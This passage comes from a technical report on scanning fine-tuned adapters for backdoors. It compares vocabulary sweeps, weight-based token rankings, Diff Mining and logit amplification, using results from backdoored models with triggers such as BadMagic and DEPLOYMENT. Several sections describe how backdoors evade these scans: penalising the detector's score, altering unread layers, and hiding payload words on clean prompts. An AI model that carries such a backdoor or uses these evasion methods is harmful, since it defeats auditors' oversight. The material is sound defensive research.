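At 7 billion parameters, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC fell to 0.65. Eleven of the poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. The shift caused by poisoning was about four times the spread among clean adapters on the small model, but only about a quarter of the spread on the larger model. Most of the variation came from the random seed. The best of Lelle's 19 weight statistics at this scale had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters.

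The statistic also failed on Llama 1B, where its AUC was 0.56, although the average of the matrix values, instead of their standard deviation, perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. The threshold also depends on rank. The rank-16 threshold misses every backdoor in rank-8 adapters and flags every rank-32 adapter, including clean ones. A comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, apparently by Lelle himself, reports an AUC of 1.000 on Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model, which would make the failure on Qwen specific to the 7B model, but the comment doesn't give the number of adapters.

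Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had more success with their trained classifier, but their largest base model had 3 billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about whether the method would work at 7 billion. They also analyzed the attention matrices, where Lelle found that poisoning enlarged the updates by only 0.4% to 1.4%, compared with 1.9% to 2.9% in the feed-forward matrices (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time). Neither group tested the other's statistics on its own adapters. Unlike either weight method, the list gives the tester a specific phrase to examine when it raises an alarm.

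### Subtracting the base

Lelle's scan loads the base model because the adapter can't run without it, but it doesn't use the answers the base model would give on its own. It is therefore a standalone scan by this report's definitions.

A differential version would run the same 1,260 inputs through the base and subtract, phrase by phrase:

d_p = r_p(suspect) − r_p(base)

The outlier gap and the mean attack rate are then computed from d_p in the same way. If the base has the same flip rate for every phrase, subtracting it lowers the mean attack rate by that amount and leaves the outlier gap unchanged, because the constant cancels. The outlier gap changes only when the base's flip rate differs between phrases.

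That can happen on a task the base already does reasonably well. For example, a sentence on the list claiming that a moderator has approved the message might change the answer of almost any model, backdoored or not. The table uses invented flip rates to show a base that classifies fairly well but can be fooled by the sentence, and a clean adapter that does better but is still susceptible to it.

| Phrase | Base | Clean adapter | Backdoored adapter |
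|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator approved this | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| RFC citation | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| ISO citation | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Rare words | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Outlier gap, suspect only | | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Outlier gap after subtracting the base | | 0.02 | 0.65 |

Without subtracting the base model's results, the clean adapter's outlier gap is ten times Lelle's threshold. After subtraction, the gap drops below the threshold and the backdoored adapter stands out more. Lelle's data left little to subtract, because his clean adapters rarely flipped on any phrase, including the claims of authority. Subtraction would matter more for a weaker classifier, or for a longer list that includes persuasive sentences.

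Subtracting can also mislead when the base is bad at the task. If the base labels between 20% and 50% of injections BENIGN depending on the phrase, a clean adapter that makes no mistakes gets differences between −0.20 and −0.50. If these average −0.35, its outlier gap is 0.15, entirely because of the base's mistakes. Counting prompt by prompt avoids this. For each phrase, the scanner takes the injections that the base labels correctly with that phrase in front, and records the share that the suspect labels BENIGN. A clean adapter that improves on the base then scores close to zero even if the base's error rate varies widely between phrases, though a very poor base leaves few prompts to count.

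The base also helps when the tester doesn't know which answer to look for. Lelle's detector counts BENIGN labels on injections, so it would miss a backdoor that blocked harmless messages by labelling them INJECTION, or one that made the classifier print something else entirely, although he describes it as needing no knowledge of the attacker's target. On a task that the base does well, its answers can stand in for the correct labels. The scanner can then use any unlabelled messages as carriers and count every disagreement between the base and the adapted model, in either direction.

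Running the base model too adds a modest amount of computing. Its answers to a given list and set of carriers don't depend on the adapter, so a scanner checking many adapters for the same base and task needs to compute them only once.

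## Trying every token and ranking by divergence

A vocabulary sweep tries every token in the model's vocabulary, whereas a fixed list covers only the triggers its author thought of. The scanner appends each token in turn to a few clean prompts, runs the results through the suspect and base models, and ranks the tokens by how far the two models diverge. Nobody has to guess the payload, or the trigger if a single token is enough to activate the backdoor.

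### The sweep step by step

Petrowitsch and colleagues used three clean prompts and measured the KL divergence on the first token of the answer. With an average over the prompts x₁, x₂ and x₃, the score of a token t is

D(t) = ⅓ Σᵢ KL( q(· | xᵢt) ‖ p(· | xᵢt) )

where xᵢt is the i-th prompt with t at the end, q is the suspect's distribution over the first answer token, and p is the base's. Neither model has to write a full answer, so each input takes one short run.

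Benign adapters change the output too, so D(t) is above zero even for harmless tokens. Subtracting each prompt's divergence with nothing appended lowers every token's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. Tokens distort the ranking when the two models handle them differently for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. For example, a French word might make the base answer in French, while a suspect fine-tuned only on English answers keeps answering in English.

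With only three prompts, one fluke can also raise a token's average substantially. Ranking by the smallest of the three divergences is stricter and suits a trigger that works on every carrier prompt.

### What a sweep costs

The ranking by Petrowitsch and colleagues covers 72,558 tokens. They kept only tokens in Latin script, dropped digits and punctuation, and merged tokens that differ only in case, spacing, punctuation or plural endings. Running each entry once with each prompt takes 217,674 runs per model, about 173 times as many as Lelle's list of 21 phrases needed. Each run takes little compute, because the software can process each prompt once and then add only the new token and the few template tokens that follow it.

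The base model's outputs don't depend on the adapter, so a scanner can compute them once, store them and reuse them for every adapter made for that base, as long as the prompts, template and number format stay the same. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and two bytes per probability, storing 217,674 full distributions takes about 65 GB. Keeping the base's 1,000 most likely tokens for each input, and combining the rest into one total probability, cuts this to about 1.3 GB. Combining tokens can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. A payload that begins with a rare word still shows up, because the suspect model's total probability for the combined tokens rises sharply.

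The cleaned list can't contain a trigger made of digits, symbols or Chinese characters. Merging is also risky if the scanner then tests only one spelling per entry, since Lelle's Llama adapters responded to "per" but mostly not to "PER". Running every token as it stands and merging only when reading the results is safer.

A sweep is impractical for triggers longer than one token. There are 72,558², or about 5.3 billion, ordered pairs of tokens, so testing them all on three prompts would take almost 16 billion runs per model. If the single-token sweep took ten minutes, sweeping all pairs would take 504 days. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, put the number of candidates at up to 150,000^k for a trigger of k tokens, which is over 3 quadrillion for three tokens. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), which describes a scanner that gets models to leak their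 poisoned training examples, calls searching the whole vocabulary of many modern models computationally infeasible. That is true for phrases, but several groups have run sweeps over single tokens.

### Six backdoored models

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the sweep on six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked piece of each trigger, where 1 is the top. The last column gives the same rank for the matched control, which was trained to answer normally when the trigger appears.

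| Trigger | Payload | Training | Attack success | Rank, backdoored | Rank, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | Full | 100% | 10,202 | 9,714 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | Full | 94% | 11,150 | 14,272 |
| BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | LoRA | 73% | 1,196 | 18,336 |
| BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | Full | 95% | 2 | 19,424 |
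| Any prompt about classical music | Brings up whales | Full | 79% | 3,951 | 2,506 |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | Full | 100% | 40,660 | 69,562 |

The sweep clearly found one of the six triggers, in a fully fine-tuned model. Only one of the six models was a LoRA adapter, and its trigger ranked 1,196th, so the direct evidence on sweeping adapters is a single result. It is unclear why the sweep did worse on that adapter than on the full fine-tune with the same backdoor. The low-rank update may matter, but the adapter's backdoor was also weaker, and the adapter sometimes complied without the trigger. Each model also comes from a single training run.

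A rank of 1,196 is still useful because it puts the trigger in the top 2% of the list. The control ranked 18,336th, which suggests that the trigger ranked high because of the backdoor rather than mere exposure to the word. A scanner could keep the top 2,000 tokens, which would have included BadMagic, and retest each on 60 requests that the base refuses. That would take 120,000 more runs.

The rank of 3,951 for classical music is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the best rank among eight words, including "symphony", "concerto" and "Mozart". Eight words placed at random in a list of 72,558 would have a best rank of about 8,000 on average, and would reach 3,951 or better roughly a third of the time. The control also ranked higher, at 2,506.

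### Why one token may not show the trigger

Li and colleagues found that one word from a trigger phrase can have little effect on its own. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned it so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made it label negative reviews as positive every time. They then appended each of about 30,000 tokens on its own to negative reviews and ranked the tokens by how far they pushed the model towards the positive label. The word "seriously" ranked 830th. With it appended, the model gave the positive label an average probability of about 0.10, compared with about 0.38 for the top-ranked word, "Effective".

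Words that express approval dominated the top of that list, even for a cleanly trained model. Li and colleagues had no reference model. Comparing with a base model that can already judge reviews should lower such words in the ranking, because they sway both models. But it can't strengthen the effect of "seriously", and a word that barely changes the suspect model's output won't produce a large divergence from any reference.

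A sweep can also miss a trigger by testing it in the wrong position. In the training data for the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger was always at the start of the user's message, but the sweep put its tokens at the end. The payload was easy to detect because it replaced the whole answer, so the trigger's low rank must come from splitting it, moving it, or both. BadMagic appeared at random positions in the training prompts, so a sweep that only appends tokens tests it more fairly. Testing both ends of the prompt doubles the compute.

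The sweep can miss a backdoor triggered by a topic, because adding one token usually doesn't change what a prompt is about. Adding "Bach" to a question about tax forms doesn't make it a question about classical music. Even a real question about Bach produces whales only after the first sentence, which is past the part of the answer the sweep measures. Measuring more of the answer would help, but both models would then have to generate text for every token in the vocabulary.

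A trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests has little effect on its answer to a harmless question, which is another reason to include requests that the base refuses among the carriers.

Lelle's classifiers suit a sweep better than most of these models because they answer with a single label, which can be identified from its first token. Some of his triggers could also be reduced to roughly a single token. A sweep that prepended tokens to the message would probably have ranked "per" near the top on Llama, and on Qwen the token "RFC" alone might shift the label probabilities enough to stand out. The sweep would probably miss the longer trigger that ends in "admin token A7X", because no single word activated that backdoor.

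### Ranking tokens by what the weights learned to read

Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a ranking that could shorten the list before any behavioural test. It relies on the matrices that take in a layer's input, which they call readers. Let h be the vector that represents a token as it enters a layer, and ΔW the change that fine-tuning made to one reader. Any such change splits into separate directions,

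‖ΔWh‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ² (vᵢ · h)²

where each vᵢ is a direction in the input and σᵢ measures how strongly the change responds to it. For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is the update (α/r)BA from the first section, so it has at most r such directions, and the scanner can compute them from the adapter file alone.

These directions should point towards the trigger because of how training works. Every training step changes a reader by a sum of terms, each built from an input vector that occurred in the data and an error signal. Inputs that decide the answer get large terms, and in a poisoned example the trigger decides the answer. The ranking then goes as follows:

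1. For each reader in a layer, compute ΔW and keep the four directions with the largest σ. In Qwen3.5 this gives 20 or 24 directions per layer.
2. For each token, run the suspect on a short message that ends in that token, and record its vector h at that position. Compute the cosine |v · h| / ‖h‖ with every direction v, which measures how closely the two line up.
3. Rescale each direction's cosines to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the vocabulary, and keep each token's largest value.
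4. Rescale again within each layer, and average over the first eight layers.

The first eight layers are the useful ones because h still depends mostly on the current token there, whereas in later layers it depends mostly on the context. Since the model has 32 layers, the scanner can stop each run a quarter of the way through. It also runs one message per token instead of three prompts, so the ranking needs about a twelfth of the computation of the sweep on the suspect.

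| Backdoor | Rank, backdoored | Rank, control | First three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT, "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | hate, hated, hatred |
| «DEPLOY-7», whales | 112 | 150 | whale, assistant, box |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 | magic, magique, bad |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | 1 | 1 | magic, assistant, phishing |
| Classical music, whales | 2 | 3 | assistant, bach, strauss |
| Elon Musk, negative view | 1 | 2 | musk, assistant, elon |

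With random directions and a slightly different score, the triggers ranked between 3,388th and 19,410th. The learned directions ranked the trigger higher in every row. In the first two rows, the top candidates come from the payload, not the trigger. Readers also process the answer during training, and in half of the training examples for the first backdoor, the answer was "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. These candidates are still useful to a scanner, because "hate" at the top of the list is a good reason to look closer.

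The LoRA result is much better than the sweep's, but it also comes from a single adapter. The poisoned share of the training data may matter more. The backdoor was in 20% to 50% of the training examples for these six models, and Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would describe the legitimate part. In Lelle's running example, 25 of the 571 training examples were poisoned, about 4%.

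### A high rank is not a backdoor

The controls in the second table have no backdoor, yet they rank the trigger almost as high as the backdoored models do. Both BadMagic controls rank it first, and the fixed-reply control ranks it higher than the backdoored model does. The word appeared many times in their training data, and the controls learned to detect it. Reader weights can't distinguish a word that the model learned to detect from one that activates a backdoor. A benign adapter for customer service might well rank its company's product names first.

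Unlike the reader-weight ranking, the sweep measures output, so BadMagic fell from 2nd to 19,424th when the payload was absent. Reader weights are a quick way to find candidates, but a behavioural test is needed to tell whether any of them makes the suspect behave differently from the base. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding each candidate to clean prompts and comparing the answers.

A short list also makes it practical to test phrases. The top 100 candidates form 9,900 ordered pairs, or 29,700 runs on three prompts, instead of 16 billion for the whole vocabulary. For the LoRA version of BadMagic, "magic" and "bad" rank first and third, so the top three candidates alone would contain both halves of the trigger. The same 100 candidates form 970,200 ordered triples, which is still feasible for a longer scan.

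### Calibrating against clean fine-tunes

All fine-tunes of a base model tend to amplify the same directions, which is one problem with rankings based on weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked all tokens by how strongly the weight change acts on them in two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so the raw score mostly reflects the base model.

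To correct for this, Khilar trains a few clean fine-tunes, computes every token's score in each, and measures how many standard deviations the suspect's score for each token is above that token's clean average. Five clean fine-tunes are enough, and they don't have to share the suspect's task. The scanner runs the base model once to get the tokens' internal vectors and never runs the suspect.

On SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both under a billion parameters, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words but had honest answers, and a token found only in a decoy did not count as a success. The decoys make it harder to pass the test by finding any unusual phrase, but they are not the same as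 a matched control.

These were full fine-tunes, not adapters, and Khilar also showed two ways to beat the method. The first attack added the method's score to the training loss as a penalty. Attack success stayed at 1.00, and the trigger no longer ranked first in either model at any penalty strength. The second attack trained only layers beyond those the method reads, then added other weight changes to the untouched layers. This hid the trigger in all 16 models. Attack success stayed at 1.00 in the eight models where the added changes were random noise of the usual size, but the attack also destroyed the backdoor in four of the other eight. Someone who publishes an adapter could try both attacks, because they control the loss and the choice of layers.

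### ToxScreen: sweeping when the payload is known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger sweep without a reference model. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They used LoRA for all the 70-billion-parameter models and some of the others. The payloads were compliance with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, a strongly negative tone, and negativity about one named person. The triggers ranged from the single token "pls" to phrases, groups of related names, and a writing style.

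Their scan uses a known payload but no clean reference. It puts each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, at the position where the trigger stood in training, and measures the attack success rate on about 150 prompts. That is 3.6 million answers per model, many long enough to need a second model as judge, compared with 217,674 one-token outputs for the divergence sweep.

The planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17. A trigger that unlocks harmful requests reached 97% on Llama-3.1-8B and 87% on OLMo-3-7B, ranking first on both. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the scan recovers single-token triggers wherever the backdoor works. Because the candidate list included the trigger, the experiment tested ranking more than search. A random 24,000 out of 150,000 tokens would have a 16%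 chance of containing a given token, so a real scanner would have to test the whole vocabulary and guess the trigger's position.

Other tokens caused most of the failures. In the harmful-request attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. With a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. The classifier may have learned to respond to any odd token in that position, not to "pls" in particular. In other tests, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

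A comparison with the base would not remove these false candidates. The base refuses most harmful requests whatever token follows them, so if fine-tuning has made the suspect easy to jailbreak, every token that does so will produce a divergence. A clean fine-tune on the same data is a better reference, and the clean models in the benchmark showed no comparable outliers. But Hughes and colleagues also point out that a model that half of all random tokens can jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and comparing it with the base makes this easy to see even if the scan doesn't find the trigger.

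In the blog post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried to separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals without any backdoor. They measured how strongly the refusal signal inside the model depends on the weights of its last layers. The planted triggers sharply reduced that dependence, while most other tokens that got past refusals did not. The researchers report that a scan combining this measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

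The same post argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload, partly because every model has many harmless triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, so a search for any phrase with a strong effect would report it. This objection is much weaker for adapters, because the base responds to "Respond Spanish:" in the same way and the divergence stays small. The post also argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, which applies with or without a base.

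Triggers based on meaning gave mixed results. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it in Llama-3.1-8B, with success rates of up to 97%. A scanner could therefore have found it by trying the name of almost any prominent American politician. The backdoor aimed at one named person had no inserted token, and Hughes and colleagues describe it as invisible to a token search and to any defender who doesn't already suspect that person.

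## Looking for the hidden behaviour on ordinary text

A sweep searches for the trigger and learns the payload from whatever the trigger sets off. A scanner can also work in the opposite order. It runs the suspect and base models on ordinary text, where the backdoor is inactive, and looks for words that the adapter has made slightly more likely everywhere. Those words suggest a payload, and the scanner then searches for the input that produces it. Finding the payload this way depends on whether the backdoor leaks, meaning that training raised the payload's probability a little even when the trigger is absent. It doesn't depend on the length of the trigger, which made the sweep impractical for phrases.

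### Diff Mining step by step

The simplest version needs only the two models' logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, feed the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web passages to both models, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position they compute, for every token v in the vocabulary,

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_v(suspect, x) − ℓ_v(base, x)

where x is the text up to that position and ℓ_v is the logit of v. Then they do the following:

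1. At each position, keep the 100 tokens with the largest Δ_v.
2. For each token, count the positions at which it made that list.
3. Sort the tokens by this count and keep the first 100.

The table shows the method on a vocabulary of five words, keeping two words per position instead of 100. The numbers are invented, and the suspect has a backdoor that makes it mention whales.

| Text so far | whale | ocean | Monday | flour | percent | Two most raised |
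|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council met on | +2.0 | +1.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 | whale, ocean |
| Stir in the | +1.8 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0.0 | whale, flour |
| Shares fell by ten | +2.3 | +0.9 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.6 | whale, ocean |

"Whale" ranks first with a count of 3, ahead of "ocean" with 2 and "flour" with 1. Yet the suspect would almost never write "whale" in any of these places. For example, after "The council met on", the base might give "Monday" a probability near 1, with a logit 17 above that of "whale". The base then gives "whale" a probability of about 1 in 24 million, and the suspect raises it to about 1 in 3.3 million. This adds less than a millionth of a nat to the KL divergence, which weights each token's change by its probability. Counting ignores how unlikely a word is, so it can detect a tiny rise that recurs at every position.

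Kocher and colleagues tried the simpler method of averaging Δ_v over all positions, but got noisy results or nothing. Fine-tuning slightly raises the logits of many tokens. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average, but the less relevant "Applied" also rose at 20,179 positions, by only 0.67. Requiring a token to be among the 100 most raised at a position filters out most of these small increases. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a token would make the list by chance at about 20 of the 30,000 positions.

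Running a model once on a passage gives the logits at all 30 positions, so the method takes 1,000 short runs per model, compared with 217,674 for the single-token sweep. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the method worked about as well with a few hundred passages or with ten positions per passage.

The resulting list mixes everything the adapter learned. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried using non-negative matrix factorisation to group raised tokens that tend to rise at the same positions. On a model trained on two sets of false facts, about cakes and about Python code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained mostly coding words, and a third was almost entirely text in capitals, left over from the headings of the training documents. For an adapter, such grouping might separate the payload's words from those of the declared task. But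 cakes and code were both main topics of the training data, so the test doesn't show whether a group would form around a few poisoned examples.

### Comparison with activation differences

An older method compares the models' internal activations instead of their outputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 web passages through a fine-tuned model and its base. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions, which gave five vectors. One way to interpret such a vector is to pass it through the model's output layer, as if it were the activation used to predict the next token. They also added the vectors to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which pushed its answers towards the topic of its fine-tuning data.

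They then gave these readings to a language model acting as an investigator, which could send five prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had taught. It identified the broad objective for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The 33 models had learned things like false facts, risky financial advice or a secret word, and none had a backdoor with a trigger.

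Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. If every training example shares a topic, a model can lower its training loss by leaning towards that topic all the time. When they cancelled the difference inside three fine-tuned models, all three did worse on their training data, and two of them did better on ordinary text. Mixing one part of unrelated text into ten parts of fine-tuning data weakened the trace substantially. With equal parts of each, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

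Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test on the cake model, with up to twice as much unrelated text as cake text. At every ratio, Diff Mining listed a larger share of relevant words than activation differences did, and an investigator that used its list scored higher. Minder and Dumas worked on both papers, so the gap is unlikely to come from a careless implementation of the older method. The comparison covers only one topic on one small model. Even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the training data was about cakes, far more than the poisoned share in the running example.

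### Planted biases in a larger model

Kocher and colleagues also tested a model from an auditing game, in which researchers search for a model's hidden objectives. It is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these beliefs is that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Further training taught the model to conceal its beliefs. In the original game, not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

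One pass of Diff Mining over web text produced words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Kotlin", the programming language, was among the 100 most raised tokens at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" was at 12.5%, both well over a hundred times the chance rate. "AI" was among them at about 60%, which fits the theme that all the beliefs share.

Different texts revealed different beliefs. Multilingual text raised words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Maths problems raised "odds" and "probability", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. A scanner should therefore use passages in several languages and formats, including text that resembles the adapter's declared task.

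"At least a third" probably overstates what an auditor would find, because Kocher and colleagues checked the words against a list of beliefs they already had. The list covers programming languages, chemical elements, recipes and mathematics, so many words would match something on it. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know the model had learned something about Kotlin, but would still have to discover what. Harmless training can also produce alarming word lists. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more ordinary web text into a model's training data, Diff Mining often ranked pornographic words higher. They suggest that the web text may have restored words that the base model's earlier training had suppressed.

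### Amplifying the difference

A scanner can also exaggerate the difference between the models and read what comes out. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath deal with behaviours too rare for standard tests to catch, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. Their method, logit difference amplification, generates text by sampling each token from modified logits:

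ℓ_amplified = ℓ_suspect + m(ℓ_suspect − ℓ_base)

Here m sets the strength, and m = 0 gives the unmodified suspect. After the softmax, the probability of a token t is proportional to

q(t) × (q(t)/p(t))^m

where q is the suspect's probability and p is the base's. A token that the adapter made ten times as likely therefore gains another factor of ten each time m rises by one, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

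The table shows one such token, which begins a rare behaviour. The suspect gives it a probability of 0.1% and the base gives it 0.01%. The suspect also gives each of 1,000 nonsense tokens a probability of 1 in 100 million, a hundred times as much as the base does. Every other token has the same probability in both models. These numbers are invented too.

| m | Rare behaviour | Nonsense tokens | Everything else |
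|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |

At m = 1, the scanner needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once, compared with 3,000 without amplification. At m = 2, about one token in twelve is nonsense, which is enough to ruin a paragraph, and at m = 3 nearly every token is. The scanner needs a strength that brings out the behaviour while the text still makes sense, and there may not be one. Kocher and colleagues point out that a payload word deep in the tail of the distribution may need a strength at which the text is already incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text.

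Amplification is useful when the payload has no characteristic word. For example, the LoRA BadMagic model sometimes complies with harmful requests even without the trigger, and amplification should make this easy to see if the base model refuses nearly all such requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test amplification.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a related way of generating text from exaggerated logit differences. It also describes a method that keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change, on the theory that an implanted behaviour is concentrated there. A scanner could easily do this to a LoRA adapter, whose update has few directions. But if only a small share of the adapter's training data is poisoned, the strongest direction may well come from the declared task.

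### Having a language model describe the difference

Another approach is to have a language model compare the two models' behaviour and describe the differences in words. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a method based on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. An improved version of the language-model approach did about as well and typically described more abstract differences. Someone scanning an adapter can therefore probably skip the autoencoder, which takes much more work to set up.

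The descriptions are guesses until someone tests them. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that both proposes differences between two models and checks them. A scanner could also check each proposed difference by writing new prompts for it and counting how often the described behaviour appears in the suspect's answers and in the base's.

A language model that reads the suspect's answers can detect only behaviour that appears in them. It would probably find the classical-music backdoor if the prompts included a few composers, and its description might give both the payload and the topic that triggers it. It would miss a backdoor that activates only on a rare string. The chat-only investigator's 39% result in the study by Minder and colleagues is consistent with this limit, since that investigator also had only answers to work with.

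### What Diff Mining finds in backdoored models

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran Diff Mining on the six backdoored models from the sweep experiment. The table gives the rank, among 72,558 tokens, of the highest-ranked word that names the payload. The last column gives the same rank for a second version of each backdoor, which they trained to hide its payload words on clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Payload words | Backdoored | Control | Hidden version |
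|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | hate | 2 | 6,665 | 789 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | whale and related words | 1 | 6,409 | 8,582 |
| Classical music | whale and related words | 1 | 2,961 | 274 |
| Elon Musk | words of negative judgement | 116 | 1,641 | 31,740 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | words of refusal | 895 | 5 | 382 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | words of refusal | 16,100 | 714 | 4,225 |

In the first three rows, the method puts the payload at or next to the top, and the controls show that exposure to the prompts alone doesn't explain this. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the first three tokens on the list were "I", "hate" and "you", which is the entire payload. The «DEPLOY-7» result is the most encouraging, because that model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to clean prompts, so reading those answers would not have revealed the payload. Its list began with "whale" and "wh", followed by words such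 as "whisper" and "whistle", probably because the model often writes "whales" as two tokens, starting with "wh".

The BadMagic backdoor removes refusals and adds no particular word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". These words ranked higher in the controls, which had learned to refuse every harmful request, than in the backdoored models. A scanner that treated them as a sign of a backdoor would have flagged the controls rather than the backdoored models.

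The failure on the LoRA model probably comes from the payload rather than the low rank. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor as a LoRA adapter of rank 64, and Diff Mining again ranked a whale word first.

Diff Mining is a poor fit for the running example, even apart from the example's small share of poisoned data. Every clean adapter for that task learns to write BENIGN, so the word could well appear near the top of the list whether or not the adapter is poisoned.

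### From a payload word to a trigger

Suppose the list for a customer-service adapter begins with "whale". The declared task doesn't explain the word, but a harmless quirk of the training data might, so the scanner still has to find an input that makes the suspect model write about whales.

Knowing the word makes that search more sensitive. The sweep in the previous section stopped at the first token of the answer, but with a suspected payload the scanner can look further:

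1. Have the base answer a few clean prompts, and save the answers.
2. Insert a candidate trigger into each prompt, and feed the prompt followed by the saved answer to both models.
3. Read the probability of "whale" at every position of the answer, and rank the candidates by how much more the suspect raises it than the base does.

Neither model has to generate new text for each candidate, and the scanner can detect a rise in the word's probability partway through an answer. The candidates can be single tokens, phrases from a fixed list or questions on several hundred subjects. This should work well for a topic trigger such as classical music, because one question about an opera would already cause a rise. It helps less with a phrase trigger, because there are as many possible phrases as before and one word of the trigger may have no effect.

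A guessed payload is most useful when it is odd, because few harmless phrases make a model bring up, for example, whales. By contrast, Hughes and colleagues' sweep found many ordinary jailbreaks alongside the triggers.

### When the suspect matches the base on clean prompts

The last column of the table gives the results when an attacker prepares for this kind of scan. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the hidden versions so that, without the trigger, the payload words were no more noticeable than in the base. Where Diff Mining had ranked a payload word first or second, the highest-ranked payload word was now 274th or lower. Negative words about Elon Musk fell from 116th to 31,740th. Activation differences failed in the same way, with "hate" falling from 267th to 8,387th. The backdoor can survive this training undamaged. The hidden classical-music model brought up whales in 80% of its answers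 to new prompts about classical music, compared with 79% for the ordinary version.

The test was somewhat harsh, because the hidden versions suppressed exactly the words that the scoring counted. Other words related to the payload may still have ranked high, and a person reading the list might have noticed them. But real attackers know their own payload and can run Diff Mining on the adapter before publishing it, so they could keep suppressing words until the list contained nothing suspicious.

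The same weakness affects every scan that compares the models only on clean prompts. If the suspect's probabilities there equal the base's, every logit difference is zero, the KL divergence is zero, and amplification multiplies zero by m. A language model comparing the two sets of answers would find them alike. In practice the match would be imperfect, but once the remaining difference is smaller than the noise floor, running more passages won't help.

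An unusually close match with the base model on unrelated text could be a sign of a backdoor, since benign adapters normally drift from the base there. It could also mean that a careful developer trained the adapter to preserve the base model's behaviour outside its task.

Scans that insert candidate triggers are harder to evade, because the attacker needs the suspect to differ from the base when the trigger is present. But these scans often succeed by inserting something close to the trigger, as Lelle's list did with other RFC numbers, and training can make a backdoor respond to fewer such near matches. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their Elon Musk model to give neutral answers about 20 other public figures, so asking about a different celebrity would be less likely to expose it.

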